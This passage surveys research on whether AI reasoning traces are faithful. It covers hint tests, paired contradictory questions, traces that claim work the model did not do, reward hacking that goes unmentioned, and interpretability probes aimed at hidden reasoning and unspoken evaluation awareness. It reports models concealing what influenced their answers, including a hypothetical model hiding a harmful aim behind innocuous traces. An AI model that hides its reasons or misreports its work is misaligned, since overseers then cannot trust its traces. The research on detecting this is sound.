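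Some of the switches may also be due to chance. Any change to a prompt can move an uncertain model to another option, and leaving out a hint that had no effect does not make a trace inaccurate. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the target option to first place, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If every hint produced that many switches by chance, they would make up 29% of the switches in the table's first row but only 6% of those in its last. The low rate for the earlier-conversation hint could therefore be partly noise. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how much of it is.

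Young found a much larger difference between the trace and the final answer. A word search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces of influenced runs but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. He infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their output. That is a strong inference, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the working anyway. Still, a user who sees only the answer will miss hints that someone with the trace could find.

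The single judge found the highest rates of acknowledgement for the hints about a stolen answer key and the grader, so models don't seem to omit mainly the hints that would make them look bad. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint may match the answer the model would have reached anyway, which leaves less to report.

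Where a hint appears also affects whether a model discloses it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares preferences in the user's message with preferences in the output of a tool the model called. Twelve of the fifteen models tested disclosed an implicit cue from the user more often than an explicit one from the tool. More reasoning effort raised disclosure by the GPT-OSS models in every condition but did not close the gaps. This is worse for supervision than the average rates suggest, because agents read most of their material through tools.

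### Opposite questions with the same answer

Hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for contradictions between answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", asked the model each question separately, and collected ten answers to each. If X and Y differ in size, exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

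One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents, and also answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that something other than the stated reasoning decided at least one of the answers, perhaps a tendency to answer no to questions worded this way.

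Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned at least slightly towards yes or no on that group of questions overall, and its errors leaned the same way. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of flagged pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The share was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

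The lowest of these figures are weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, and a model can give the same answer to both questions in an ambiguous pair without any fault in its reasoning. Ambiguity could explain all the flagged pairs for the best models, but not a rate of 13%.

Arcuschin and colleagues also raise a more innocent explanation of the contradictions, that the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film in the first question and a different one in the second, each trace may accurately show the facts behind its answer. In the median model, 52% of flagged pairs involved changed facts but no change of argument. The researchers doubt this explanation because the changes look motivated, with the model citing the correct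 value in one question and a wrong one in the other. But they had selected pairs in which the model does well on one question and badly on the other, so this pattern would appear even if the recall errors were unmotivated.

The paper's other evidence is stronger. In 18% of the median model's flagged pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. Probes of the model's internal vectors could also partly detect its leaning before it wrote any reasoning.

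The same researchers found traces in which a model claimed to have done work that the trace doesn't contain. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, was given a problem from the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for university students. The task was to find the whole numbers *n* for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2 that failed, and then stated that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer is right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model classed the step as invalid. It had probably recalled or guessed the answer, in which case the examination it cited played no part in producing the answer. Such steps were rarer in reasoning models than in ordinary models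 from the same three developers.

### What a missing hint does not show

The hint tests show that a trace can omit something that influenced the answer, but the answer may still depend on the written steps. Suppose a prompt suggests that 17 × 24 is 398, and the model writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 58, then 340 + 58 = 398. The trace omits the hint, which may well have caused the wrong 58. The answer could still depend on that 58, as answers did in many of the experiments that edited numbers in a trace.

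Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tried to measure how much of a hint's influence passes through a trace that never mentions it. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the trace it leads to. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint has two effects, which they average over many questions:

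$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint to the question but keeps the trace the model generated without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the hint from the question but keeps the trace the model generated with it. In the multiplication example, the indirect effect is how much the probability of 398 rises when the model is given the lines containing 58 but no hint.

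The experiments used three small models and three sets of questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for every model and question set, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. When tags in the prompt revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. The indirect effect was generally larger when black squares, a subtler hint, marked the right options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, traces written with the tags present made the hinted answer less likely.

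So a trace can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Such traces therefore sometimes affect the answer, but that doesn't make them faithful. A one-sided argument written to reach the professor's option would also make a later reader, or the model itself, more likely to choose that option. Some traces also state an answer before the model gives its final one, and part of the indirect effect may come from the model copying that earlier answer.

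Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions occur because a forward pass involves a vast number of operations, and no short text could list every influence on them. To test this, they sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one in *k* mentioned the hint. For Google's small Gemma model, the rate rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16 when the hint was the professor's opinion, but barely changed for the tags and the black squares. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning includes the hint even when the written trace doesn't mention it.

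That conclusion doesn't follow. If each trace has an independent chance *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has probability *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in *k* = 16 independent attempts is 89% for *p* = 0.13 and still below 2% for *p* = 0.001. Two hints with different chances of being mentioned would therefore be enough to produce a rising curve for one and a flat curve for the other, whatever the reason for the difference. A supervisor also normally has only one trace to read, and sixteen more attempts at the question would not show what decided the answer in that trace.

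Their language-model judge was also weak. It found only 31% of the traces that human annotators marked as mentioning the hint. They therefore repeated two other tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held. In one of these tests, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, which often changed the answer even when the trace had omitted the hint, in up to 60% of cases for one small model.

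### Traces as explanations and traces as evidence

Barez and colleagues conclude from results of this kind that traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. They accept that traces improve performance, but warn that readers will mistake a convincing rationale for a description of how the model computed its answer. Levy and colleagues make a similar point using Catalan numbers. Nobody would offer the earlier numbers in the sequence as an explanation of how the last one was produced.

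Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete and ask whether they still contain enough to catch a model misbehaving. They distinguish two reasons a model might reason in writing. It can't do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning, but on easier ones it may do so out of habit, which can change with training or if the model detects that it is being monitored.

Hint tests mostly measure whether a model habitually writes down what influenced its answer, rather than whether it needs to. A model can adopt a professor's answer without a long chain of steps, so it doesn't need to write about the professor. Korbak and colleagues criticize existing faithfulness tests for not separating necessity from habit and for typically using simple questions. A model that doesn't mention a professor's influence on a multiple-choice question could still be unable to plan a complicated cyberattack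 without writing the plan down.

A model may need written steps to work out a harmful plan but not to form the motive behind it. It could decide in a single pass to weaken a program's security, then write pages of ordinary engineering in which every line is necessary and none mentions the aim. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that harmful reasoning might stay hidden in this way even on hard tasks, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. Young reports a finding by Chen and colleagues that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

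The two camps disagree more about what a trace is for than about the facts. Certifying that an answer was reached for good reasons requires a complete account, and the evidence supports Barez and colleagues' view that a trace can't be trusted to provide one. An incomplete account can still help someone looking for signs of trouble. A trace containing "Let's hack", an example from Korbak and colleagues, is a good reason to investigate, though a trace without such signs proves little. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise think traces are better for discounting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. How much a monitor can catch also varies from model to model, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

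### Comparing the trace with the vectors inside

Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, the technique that revealed intermediate values at filler dots, to look inside the network for hints that the written trace left out. In traces that never named the hint, words from it such as "professor" appeared among the lens's top five tokens at some positions, often near the word "answer", after "however", or at the start of a numbered step. But the hint was still in the prompt, and attention can carry its words forward whether or not they affect the answer.

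The logit lens is also crude because it treats a middle layer's vector as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues proposed a replacement, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes verbalizable information as information a model does not output but could if asked.

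A Jacobian is a table that gives, for each number going into a calculation, how much each number coming out would change if the input changed slightly. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ and position *t*, and let *L* be the last layer. The lens for layer $\ell$ is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The sum covers the effects of a small change at position *t* on the final vectors at that position and all later ones, and the average is over many positions in ordinary text. To read a vector, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the usual output step, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a direction in the middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues approximate a vector as a sum of at most 25 of these directions. They call the set of vectors that equal such a sum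 the J-space.

If the lens ranks "professor" highly while the model is writing about units, that is evidence that the vector tends to push the model towards saying "professor" now or later, but it does not show that the professor decided the answer. *U-Space* (2026) notes that averaging over many texts makes the direction reflect the model's general disposition to say a word, rather than the word's role in one prompt. The lens can also miss things that no single token expresses, because each of its directions stands for one token. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough estimate that a sum is near 92 might be an example.

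In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to sort faithful traces from unfaithful ones. They ran each finished trace through a small model, divided it into five stretches, and averaged the vectors in each stretch and layer. They then compared pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question to find the words whose directions best separated the two. A simple classifier judged new traces by how strong these directions were and how they changed through the trace and the layers.

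The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier ran on vectors from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Traces | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with misleading hints (BonaFide) | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Algebra | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Logic | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.768 | 0.773 |
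| Biomedical questions | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The best rival methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, and a small language model that read only the text did little better than chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is easier to detect from the route information takes through the network than from the visible text.

The set-up supports a weaker claim, because the vectors came from Qwen3 and Llama as they processed finished text. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces, and four wrote the others. If Llama wrote a trace, replaying it through Llama with the same prompt would recover the original vectors, because the text determines them. For every other trace, the method examines the internal state of a model reading the text and does not directly measure the computation that produced the answer.

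The labels are a second problem. BonaFide counts a trace with a hint as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and that acknowledgement is visible in the text. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting that the trace discusses the prompt. The words that separated the two groups, such as "text", "provided" and "statement", are consistent with this. The weak text-only judge had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have closed much of the gap. Human experts labelled the other traces without any independent record of what the model had computed. High accuracy therefore means that the classifier agrees with a hint test or with human judgement, and it inherits the errors of both.

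A better check starts with a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model organism, which is a model set up to show a particular behaviour for study, in this case awareness of being evaluated that it doesn't put into words. The test is how well the lens readouts separate cases with this behaviour from cases without it. The word groups and layer range for the lens come from Gurnee and colleagues or were otherwise fixed without reference to the labels, so nobody could tune them to fit.

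A readout that predicts behaviour may only correlate with its cause. To establish the cause, an experimenter has to change the vector and check whether the answer changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California and the model answered "Sacramento". For the physics question, an experimenter could suppress the direction for "professor" while the model writes its trace, and in a separate run suppress an unrelated direction by the same amount. If the model abandoned option C only in the first run, the professor had influenced the answer, regardless of what the model wrote about units in its trace.
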